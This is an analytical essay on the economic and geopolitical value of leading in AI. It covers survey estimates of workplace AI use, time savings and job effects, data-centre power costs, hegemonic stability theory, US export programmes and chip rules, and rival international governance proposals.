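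Some critics think the historical comparison proves too little. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But in the version on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, the blogger calls the step from gradual effects to normal technology a "non sequitur". The logical point is correct, because a technology can arrive gradually and still turn out unlike any before it. Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument that nothing sudden will follow the gradual beginning, which is presumably why they went on to deny that AGI is a milestone. The blogger also argues that the United States and the West must keep control of AI's direction. That does not follow either, because if AI is unlike anything before, nobody can be sure that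 a Western government would control it well.

War is the hardest case for a theory based on the whole economy. A few hundred specialists with the best hacking model could do great damage even if most firms in their country had never used AI. The atomic bomb changed the balance of power in 1945 without being used in the wider economy. Ding answers that the United States won influence in the two world wars by turning an exceptionally productive economy into military strength. That argument works for a long war fought with ships, aircraft and drones, which must be built in large numbers. It is weaker for a short war or an attack on computer networks, which could be decided before a productive economy had time to matter. A government could reasonably follow Ding on schools and factories and still want its military AI to be among the best.

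### Another contest to win

Calling AI a general-purpose technology does not by itself end national rivalry. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) is an interview with Ding, and so is ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, whose subtitle is about how America can win the century. Interviewers choose such titles, but Ding also uses this language, writing in his reply to the reviewers that the United States was well placed to win the "AI diffusion race". His main disagreement with the officials who wrote of winning AI is over how to win.

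AI could improve welfare in a country without making it a great power, and Ding's theory leaves such countries out. Kang recalls Ding's observation that high income per person does not make a country a great power, as Switzerland shows. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore lead the world in using AI, with adoption rates of nearly 60%, and they do not need their own frontier models to do so. Neither will become a hegemon this way, but their residents could still get better medicine or higher wages. Ding told ECIPE that Europe also has good prospects, even without technology giants, if it cares only about productivity. Europeans who also want to be independent of American suppliers have more reason to worry.

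Governments can also compete over diffusion, and to do so they have to measure it. Victor Seow, a historian of technology who reviewed Ding's book, asks who decides what counts as success. China's 70% target for smart devices and AI agents could reward a ministry for installing systems that nobody finds useful. American officials compete over diffusion abroad when they promote exports of the American AI stack. Countries need not compete over wide use at home, because French hospitals lose nothing when Japanese hospitals learn to use AI well. But if success means that most of the world runs on American systems, every country that chooses Chinese ones counts as a loss for the United States, even if that country's people are better off.

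## Is the lead reaching workers and firms at home?

American officials have promised that leading in AI will bring well-paid jobs and raise living standards for "all Americans". By late 2026 the clearest gains had gone to companies that sell AI and computing power, and to a minority of workers who use AI heavily. Most firms had seen no change in productivity or staffing. The United States leads in building AI but ranks only 21st in the share of people who use it.

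### How many Americans use AI at work?

Estimates of AI use run from 16% to 78%, and most of them can be right because they measure different things. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of charts from the consultancy Kent Applied, tracks the answers, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also weights them by each firm's number of employees. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports how often employees say they use AI in their jobs. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives results from the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers adults aged 18 to 64. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, adds a survey of senior executives.

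| What the survey counts | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | September–October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| The same, weighted by employees | 32% | November 2025–January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Employed adults who use generative AI for work | 45.2% | May 2026 | Nordqvist |
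| Employees who use AI at least a few times a year | 53% | August 2026 | Gallup |
| Employees who use AI at least a few times a week | 32% | August 2026 | Gallup |
| Employees who use AI daily | 16% | August 2026 | Gallup |

Firm size explains some of the spread. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employ 56%. Large firms also use AI more, so the share of firms that use AI is lower than the share of workers employed by those firms.

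Allen thinks such differences are the main reason the surveys disagree. But when the Census researchers weighted their figures by employment, the share rose only from 18% to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points separating the Census figure from the executives' figure. Much of the rest probably comes from how the questions are worded and who answers them. Allen suggests executives may feel pressure to report using AI, and businesses answering the Census may think only substantial use counts.

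Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% of businesses said they used it. When it began asking about "any of its business functions", the figure jumped to about 18%. The increase from 17.3% to 24.6% over the following eleven months is better evidence of growth because the question stayed the same.

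The Census Bureau's question about AI use has since changed again. Trump's order renaming AI required the bureau to ask, from 19 October 2026, whether businesses use "Super Intelligence or SI", as Willison (2026) noted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The form explains that SI used to be called AI, but a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements might still hesitate to say yes.

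These figures don't measure whether AI has changed how firms produce things. In organisations that have introduced AI, 65% of employees told Gallup in May 2026 that it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. This resembles early electrification, when factory owners installed motors but kept the old layout.

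### Wide use without frontier models

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) measures use as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. The company estimates this share from data its own software collects, adjusted for differences between countries in devices and internet access. In the second quarter of 2026, the share reached 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore, according to the Thai news service RYT9 (2026). The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) reports close to 50% for Ireland, France and Norway, 40.6% for South Korea, 33.0% for the United States and 24.7% for Japan.

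The only figure for China is older and less reliable. tbreak's *UAE beats the world on AI adoption*, using Microsoft's 2025 data, puts AI adoption there at about 20%, double the level before DeepSeek released R1 that January. Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*. The estimate also can't be compared with Beijing's official targets, because those count devices and software agents.

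The two countries that lead at the frontier are not the two that use AI most widely, and Singapore, Ireland and Norway use it widely without building frontier models. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes high adoption to early investment in digital infrastructure, skills and government use. Trust in AI may also help. It is about 67% in the UAE and 32% in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption*.

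But small, rich countries have an advantage in such a ranking. The UAE has no region like rural Mississippi, and a third of working-age Americans is about 70 million people, several times the UAE's population. The American figure may also be too low. In the Real-Time Population Survey, about half of adults under 65 were using generative AI outside work in November 2025, while Microsoft's estimate a few months later was 31.3% for all uses. The ranking still holds if Microsoft misses a similar share of users in every country, but nobody has shown that this is the case.

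Japan's experience suggests a more complicated connection between the frontier and use. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models that have become better at Asian languages. As frontier developers, most of them foreign, improved their products, more people in Japan found them worth using. Progress at the frontier therefore mattered to use in Japan, even though Japan did not have to produce it.

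### The hours saved

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, provides the best regular estimate of what American workers gain from generative AI. They ask people how much longer their work would have taken without it. Averaged over users and non-users, the time saved rose from 1.6% of work hours in early 2025 to 2.2% in early 2026, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week.

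If workers had used all the time they saved to produce more, productivity growth over the year would have been about half a percentage point higher. That would be a respectable contribution in a country where productivity has grown by about 2% a year since the Second World War. But people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI, and those who finish early may not use the time to produce more. Official productivity figures can't yet be used to check for this gain, because they vary by more than half a point for many other reasons.

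Few of these hours go to the typical worker. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) used a survey of 38,375 adults that Northeastern University ran in the summer, and found that 55% of workers use AI for work less than once a month. The 9% who save eight or more hours a week account for over half of the hours saved. Savings rise steeply with education, income and seniority. In *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, Jones (2026) likewise found that AI users were more likely to hold good jobs already, which is a reason not to credit AI with the quality of those jobs.

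Firms have noticed less effect from AI than their employees have. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had affected their organisation's operating profit at all, about the same as a year earlier. These answers are compatible because a firm whose staff save 2% of their time might not see it in the accounts, especially after paying for the software.

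The same executives expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% and lowering employment by 0.7%. Their employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Businesses have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. According to TechInformed (2026), a government working paper found that just over 20% expected in late 2025 to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were. But the reasons early adopters gave for using it did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. There is therefore more reason to trust forecasts of use than forecasts of effects, and executives who answered before the latest AI agents came out may have underestimated AI's effects.

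Many AI services are free, so much of their value to consumers doesn't show up in profits or wages. For *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, a 2025 article in The Wall Street Journal, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which for 82 million users comes to about $97 billion a year. The estimate is for 2024, when fewer people used AI, and it relies on answers to a hypothetical offer. Canadians who use the same free chatbots get the same kind of benefit.

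### Who has made money

Sales of computing power have grown much faster than the profits of the customers buying it. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) reports that Google's cloud business grew by 63% and Amazon's by 28% in the first quarter of 2026. The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced in July that quarterly revenue in its main cloud segment had risen by 32% to $39.3 billion. These figures include cloud services unrelated to AI, and the companies must pay for an enormous building programme out of this revenue. The Next Web points out that the programme makes sense only if customers eventually see gains.

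Shareholders have already benefited, because share prices reflect expected profits as well as actual ones. But the richest tenth of American households own well over four-fifths of the shares that households hold, so a rise in Nvidia's price does little for most families. Some of the gains go abroad. Norway's sovereign wealth fund counts Nvidia and Microsoft among its largest holdings, so Norwegians share in the profits of America's lead without building a frontier model.

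### Jobs lost, created and never filled

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over six months. In the survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, concluded "So Far, So Good".

That reading is a little too optimistic, because most of the firms reporting no change were not using AI. The 4.3% of firms that did report an effect were equal in number to about a quarter of those using AI at the time. The answers are also imprecise. In the first survey, two years earlier, 5.4% of firms reported an effect when only about 5% were using AI, so some must have been mistaken or thinking of indirect effects. Still, reported increases and decreases nearly cancelled out in both surveys and were similar for small and large firms.

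In the most worrying estimate, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two organizations attribute the gap to people whom employers never hired, which would explain why it doesn't appear in layoff counts, and name AI as a possible cause.

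AI seems unlikely to have been the main cause at first, given the timing. White-collar employment began to fall in spring 2023, but only 3.7% of businesses were using AI in production that September. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic could explain an early decline. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. AI could have become the main cause later. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar jobs that differ in how much of the work AI can do, and check whether hiring fell at the firms that adopted it.

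Goldman Sachs has tried to count the jobs lost and gained. In December 2026, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported that companies had attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while employers nationwide lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give a reliable net change in jobs, because the first depends on the reasons companies give for layoffs, which may flatter them, and the second depends on a trend. The new jobs also go to different people in different places, and they end when the data centres open.

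Software is a useful test because AI is good at writing it. Microsoft reports that the number of American software developers rose by 8.5% in 2025 to a record of about 2.2 million, and in March 2026 was about 4% higher than a year earlier. When software becomes cheaper to write, customers may order enough more of it to keep developers busy. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells coding tools, and beginners could still face a shortage of jobs even though the total has grown.

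The most careful evidence on wages comes from Denmark, but it covers only the period up to 2024, before AI agents became common. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers to payroll records. Users saved about 3% of their time, but average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out any larger than 1%. Nobody has shown that AI has since raised or lowered the pay of American workers in general.

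### Who pays for the power?

Data centres can raise or lower their neighbours' electricity bills. A power company has large fixed costs for its lines and substations, and a big new customer helps to pay them. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that inflation-adjusted electricity prices tended to fall between 2019 and 2024 in the states where demand grew fastest. But when power stations are scarce, new demand pushes up the price everyone pays.

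This happened in PJM, the grid that serves 67 million people in Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power companies to have enough capacity ready for a given year. The bill for 2025–26 rose to $14.7 billion from $2.2 billion the year before, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of it to existing and expected data centres. That $9.3 billion is about $140 for each person in the region. Businesses, including the data centres, pay part of it, but so do households, whether or not they use AI or own shares in Google.

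Local people may also have to pay for power lines built for a data centre that never opens. Ohio's regulators reduced this risk in 2025 by making large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio pay for at least 85% of the power they say they will need, for up to 12 years. Rules like these keep more of the cost with the companies that profit. Data centres also bring in property tax and construction work, but many states have given up some of the revenue through tax exemptions intended to attract them.

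### What would be lost without the lead?

Time saved at work and free help at home come from using AI, so a country can have them without leading. A rough calculation shows how much of their time savings Americans might owe to being first. The share of work hours they saved grew by 0.54 percentage points in a year. At that rate, if they had always used models seven months behind the best, the average Chinese delay from 2023 to 2025, the share would have been about 0.3 points lower. They would have saved 1.8% of work hours instead of 2.2%, or about 85% as much.

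The loss might be smaller still, since savings also grow as people learn to use the models they already have. But the calculation assumes that foreign developers would have made as much progress without American models to copy, and would have offered their own as cheaply. It also assumes that AI progress is steady, and a delay causes a larger loss when progress speeds up.

Most profits, by contrast, go where the companies and their owners are. If American developers and cloud companies earned an extra $100 billion in profit, the federal government could collect $21 billion in corporate tax, or about $60 for each American. For now it will collect less, because companies can deduct the cost of new equipment immediately. A successful industry also brings suppliers and highly paid research jobs, and its former employees start new companies nearby.

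Much of the benefit to workers and firms at home depends more on having a strong industry than on being first. Taiwan earns a great deal from AI by making the chips, and the world's second-best developer can still pay high wages and taxes. Being first matters more if customers all want the best model, because its developer would then take most of the profit. But the use of Chinese open-weight models suggests that many customers are content with something cheaper. Data-centre jobs depend even less on the lead, since a company can run models designed in California at data centres in Ireland or Malaysia.

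Security of supply is a stronger argument for having an AI industry at home. A hospital that relies on a foreign model could lose it in a diplomatic quarrel, as Chinese companies lost access to the best American chips. For most purposes, a slightly older model running on local computers would be enough, and nobody could cut it off. Cyber defence is an exception, since even a few months' lead gives defenders time to fix weaknesses.

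For workers, the best case for leading concerns a future in which AI replaces them in large numbers. Income would then move from wages to the owners of models and chips. A government with jurisdiction over those owners could tax them to support people who had lost their jobs, but a government that imported its AI would find the owners much harder to tax. Mass replacement has not happened and no such tax exists yet, and the lead would help displaced workers only if Congress decided to share the proceeds.

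## What do other countries gain from one country's lead?

So far, other countries have mostly gained the chance to buy American AI and download Chinese AI for free, with little say in how either develops. American and Chinese officials both promise to share the benefits. A well-known theory explains why a leading country might keep such a promise, but its critics expect leading countries to share only on terms that suit themselves.

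### Why a dominant state might serve others

The economist Charles Kindleberger made the classic argument that the world can benefit from having a dominant country. In a 1973 book he argued that the Great Depression was so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy. Britain no longer could, and the United States was not yet willing. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008) lists three things Kindleberger expected a leader to do: keep its market open to imports, lend abroad when times are bad, and supply emergency funds in a crisis. His idea became known as hegemonic stability theory.

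Kindleberger considered economic stability a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one country can benefit without leaving less for the others. Countries tend to contribute too little to such goods because each would rather let the others provide them. A dominant country may benefit enough from the good to provide it alone, and the others then benefit without contributing.

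The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner accepted much of this but expected the leader to act in its own interest. The leader might force markets open or threaten to cut off trade unless others shared the costs. But a self-interested leader can also be generous. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, recall that after 1945 the United States let Western Europe and Japan depart from free trade because it wanted to keep them on its side.

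*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) uses simple mathematical models to show that a leader's decline can leave the other countries better off. To illustrate with an invented example, suppose three countries could build a basic centre for testing AI systems at a cost of 5, or a full one at a cost of 15. The basic centre is worth 8 to the largest country and 2 to each of the others, and the full one is worth 16 and 4. The largest country builds the basic centre because it gains 3 from it (8 − 5) and would gain only 1 from the full one (16 − 15). The others pay nothing and gain 2 each.

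Now suppose the three countries become equal in size, so that the basic centre is worth 4 to each and the full one 8. None will build even the basic centre alone. But if they split the cost of the full one, each pays 5, for a net gain of 3. The smaller countries then do better than they did under the leader, and the former leader is no worse off. If they fail to agree, they get nothing, which is the outcome Kindleberger feared.

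History does not settle which is more likely. Krasner's own study of trade since 1820 supported the theory in only three of six periods, according to Cohen. Webb and Krasner found that world trade kept growing faster than output after America's relative decline in the 1950s and 1960s. But this was a weak test of the theory, because the United States was still by far the largest economy.

Kindleberger's argument fits AI rather poorly, because most of what a leader in AI can offer is not a public good. Nvidia can refuse to ship a chip, and OpenAI can close an account. A leader that can exclude other countries can also charge them for access or attach conditions. What other countries gain therefore depends on who gets access, what they pay, whether they can refuse the offer or leave later, and who writes the rules.

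### The case for democratic leadership

The best-known plan for sharing the benefits of a lead is the "entente" that Dario Amodei of Anthropic described in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. Eventually, even the adversaries would be better off accepting this bargain than continuing to compete. Amodei compared the offer to Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace.

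Anthropic's fullest explanation of why democracies should lead in AI is its May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028. The company argues that the political system under which developers build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it, and so whose interests it serves. It fears that AI could replace the human enforcers whom repressive governments need, and points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine face recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. According to Anthropic, China's exports of such technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent.

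Anthropic argues that a government can put a new AI capability to military use within weeks. If a Chinese developer had been first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic also expects a lead to reinforce itself, because other countries would want to join the stronger side and their business and support would strengthen it further. Washington would also have more leverage when it asked Beijing to cooperate on AI governance.

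The promised gain for a country like Kenya or Chile is protection from imported surveillance and foreign hackers, and access to AI that it has more reason to trust. The comparison with China is the most persuasive part of the case, because someone who distrusts Washington may still prefer a leading country that courts, newspapers and voters can restrain.

The claim that the country that invents a technology sets its rules is weaker. European companies build few frontier models, but Google and Meta obey European privacy law in Europe because they want European customers. A government with a large market can therefore influence technology invented elsewhere, though a small country cannot do this alone. A government's cruelty at home does not prove that it threatens other countries. Anthropic's point about exported surveillance tools connects cruelty at home to harm abroad, but a ban on those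 exports would address that harm more directly than a lead in AI.

Even Anthropic's favourable scenario would leave buyers with less choice of supplier. In it, American AI becomes the "backbone of the global economy", and Chinese companies find customers only in a few autocracies. A ministry in Nairobi could still use competition between OpenAI and Google to get a lower price, but it would have no frontier supplier outside the reach of American policy.

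### Who is in the coalition?

Jordan Ryan (2026), a former United Nations official, replied in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* to a later essay in which Amodei asked governments to test frontier models and block dangerous ones. Ryan welcomes that proposal but objects that its international part again relies on a coalition of democracies. An engineered virus would spread across the coalition's borders. Inspectors need to see what happens in countries outside it, and those countries are unlikely to cooperate under rules they had no part in writing. Ryan notes that Amodei's essay mentions the developing world only once, as a recipient of benefits that the coalition "might choose to distribute".

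Such a coalition would leave out most of the world's people. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden estimated that 72% of the world's population lived under autocracies in 2024. It counts India as an autocracy, which many would dispute, but the share is still more than half without India. Even citizens of a small democracy inside the coalition would have no vote in American presidential elections.

Promises to share later are also hard to enforce. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for an Indian nuclear power station at Tarapur for about thirty years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress tightened the conditions for nuclear exports in 1978, and by the early 1980s France had taken over the supply. The United States had a serious reason to stop. But a country that runs its hospitals on foreign AI would want to know who decides what counts as a serious reason, and whether it could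 find another supplier.

Ryan prefers the example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which include rivals as well as friends. But that treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards the disarmament they promised, and more than fifty years later all five still have them. Ryan concedes that some dangers are harder to inspect than reactors. Talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected a draft that had taken years to negotiate. Ryan therefore proposes designing inspection methods for AI early, through the UN General Assembly, and giving the most exposed countries a central part in setting standards.

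Democratic governments can misuse AI too, as Amodei accepts. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called for firm limits on democracies' use of mass surveillance and propaganda against their own people. The following month, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance but said it supported "lawful foreign intelligence" work. That distinction is normal in American law, and it means that people in other countries, such as Brazil or Germany, have to rely on weaker limits than those that protect Americans.

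### American AI on a menu

The Trump administration's main offer to other countries is the American AI Exports Program, which grew out of a July 2025 executive order. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* gives its goals as advancing American leadership and making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion in the rollout. By July 2026, groups of companies had submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

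In November the Commerce Department chose 33 of these groups. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, says that each had to offer every layer of an AI system, from hardware and data to models, security and applications. American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments and companies as a "menu". The chosen groups get faster export licence reviews, help from officials in dealing with foreign governments, and priority for federal financing.

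Buyers could gain from the programme. A health ministry with few engineers may prefer one working system to a dozen separate contracts, and American loans could make it affordable. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for single deals that cover only some layers, which should help a country that wants American chips but its own applications. But buyers still have to pay for the AI. In a Department of Commerce statement, William Kimmitt, the official in charge of trade promotion, told companies that he wanted the world's AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values". That leaves buyers little say in the standards.

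The AI Exports Program may not change much. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, one of the companies chosen, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If the programme only speeds up such sales, the sellers would gain most.

Anthropic supports the programme, partly because "locking in" American infrastructure now would deny Chinese companies a foothold abroad. But being locked in is a disadvantage for the buyer, because a government that has stored its records in one company's system and trained its staff on it will find it hard to bargain when the contract is up for renewal.

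The United States sets conditions on other countries' access to advanced chips. The November chip rule requires licences for those going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States. An exporter may therefore need a licence to supply a Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur but not an American-owned one in the same city. The exception has a security purpose, because American officials can more easily hold an American company to account if chips go missing. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors.

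The rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units on the American government's scale of chip performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre in Malaysia could lose its supply of chips even if it complied with every Malaysian law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says officials are still committed to the "global adoption of American technology".

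Countries affected by the rule had no formal chance to comment before it took effect, though anyone may comment until 19 January 2027. Singapore is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Singapore was an early member of Pax Silica, a group of countries the United States brought together to secure AI supply chains, but the licences still apply to it. In June, Washington announced plans to expand the group, according to Combs's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In August, the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

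Foreign governments do have some bargaining power. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have divided the world into tiers with different access to AI chips. After partner countries and American companies protested, the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and it has now formally withdrawn most of it. Foreign objections probably carry the most weight when American sellers share them.

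### One restricted model and many free ones

Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected partners was a small test of how a leader in AI treats everyone else. The company restricted the model because it could help attackers as well as defenders. The first partners Anthropic named included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

Some of the benefit spread far beyond these partners. When Firefox's developers used the model to repair their browser, users in Lagos and Los Angeles received the same free update. This comes close to a public good in Kindleberger's sense. But a Nigerian bank with its own software got this kind of help only if it or a supplier had access to the model. A private company in San Francisco decided who needed protection first. An international body might have chosen differently, though it might also have taken so long that attackers caught up.

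Chinese open-weight models do better on access and price, because they are usually free and users can keep the version they have even if the developer later stops publishing. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, expects open models to bring significant benefits to developing countries, but thinks that models such as DeepSeek's R1 also serve Chinese strategy by shaping technical standards and reducing reliance on American technology. That strategy does not reduce the money a Kenyan start-up saves by using a free model.

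People without computers to run free models on may have to pay to use someone else's. In the scenario Anthropic wants to avoid, Washington fails to tighten its controls, Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres in poorer countries with "good enough" Chinese models, and Beijing gains influence there. The concern is reasonable, and it applies equally to American data centres. Rivalry between the two powers can benefit other countries, because a country that can choose between American and Chinese data centres has a better chance of getting good terms from either.

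A model can also be available in a country without being useful there. Africa Is a Country's *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026) compares eight ways people talk about AI in Africa, one of which concerns language. A system that handles Yoruba, Wolof or Zulu badly makes those languages, and the worldviews they express, "computationally peripheral". African groups such as Masakhane and Lelapa are working on this problem. An open-weight model helps them because they can retrain it, while users of a closed model have to wait for its owner to improve it.

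According to another of the eight essays, Africa is already part of the AI economy, "though often on subordinated terms". It supplies minerals, data and cheap labour, while the profits and ownership are elsewhere. On this view, a fair account of what Africans gain from another country's lead has to subtract what they contribute. The essay also warns that describing Africa's position this way can make Africans seem passive.

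Many governments have responded by claiming "digital sovereignty", or control over the technology their countries depend on. Kenya and Rwanda, for example, have passed laws to keep certain data under local control, according to Scott. The African essay is sympathetic but warns that "declaring authority is not the same as possessing material control." Passing a law does not give a country the ability to make chips, and a state that keeps everyone's data at home can use that data against its own citizens. The essay therefore cautions against assuming that the state will be what frees people.

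### Who else could write the rules?

China's government offers an alternative to American leadership. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The same day, his government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, in which it promises developing countries help with infrastructure, training and open-source technology and supports a leading role for the UN. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai.

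The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, an earlier Chinese project, suggests what to expect from a world AI organisation. The bank opened in Beijing in 2016, and China holds just over a quarter of the votes, enough to block major decisions. But it has lent heavily to India, China's rival. A world AI organisation could likewise share real benefits while giving China influence over the rules. Its charter would be more informative than Li's speech, especially about who votes, who pays and whether members get computing power or only courses.

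The United Nations offers other countries the most representation but the fewest resources. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel has 40 members who serve as individuals, and no more than two may have the same nationality. Their job is to assess the evidence on non-military AI without prescribing policy. When the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel could give a small country expert advice that does not come from a seller, but it cannot provide chips.

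India used its AI summit in New Delhi that month to speak for countries that are not at the frontier. The summit's motto was a Sanskrit phrase that the Indian government translates as "welfare for all, happiness for all". More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration with a charter on spreading access to AI, but the charter is voluntary and obliges nobody to lower prices or share models. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." India also joined Pax Silica that week, seeking a better place for itself in the American supply chain. It probably saw no conflict between this and seeking wider access for everyone.

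Britain's proposal is the newest and the least defined. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, an announcement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" that would keep humans in control of AI at all times and cover independent checks, beneficial use and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham wants to negotiate it when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The G20 includes China, India and Brazil, so the compact could reach further than a coalition of democracies, though most African countries would have to speak through the African Union's single seat. Disclosing incidents would help even countries that build no AI, because they run the same software. Britain would gain prestige, and perhaps some business for its AI testers, but it has too little power over chips or models to dictate terms.

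Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that people who focus on Washington and Beijing overlook how much rule-making already happens elsewhere. A project at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that these bodies have similar aims but pursue them in different ways. On transparency, for example, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov concludes that countries can cooperate without identical laws. The study is better evidence that countries share aims than that they share power, since almost any government will endorse accountability on paper.

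Turbov argues more convincingly that hosting a negotiation gives influence to countries without frontier models. ASEAN has separate agreements or talks on AI with the United States, China and India, and has not had to choose among them. The African Union said in 2022 that Africans should write their own ethics and policies for AI, and in 2024 that global rules should "reflect the perspectives of the Global South". Its 55 members could also jointly negotiate prices, data protection and a right to switch suppliers. They would have more bargaining power as a group, because few companies would want to lose a whole continent's business, while Microsoft or Alibaba could do without a customer as small as Togo.

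## Does seeking a lead make AI safer or more dangerous?

A lead can make AI safer if the leader gives up some of it to take precautions, but competing for a lead gives every developer a reason to take risks. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies wanted to slow down, and President Trump refused because he wanted the United States to stay ahead. He did agree with Xi Jinping on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, which does not require either country to slow down.

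### Trading safety for speed

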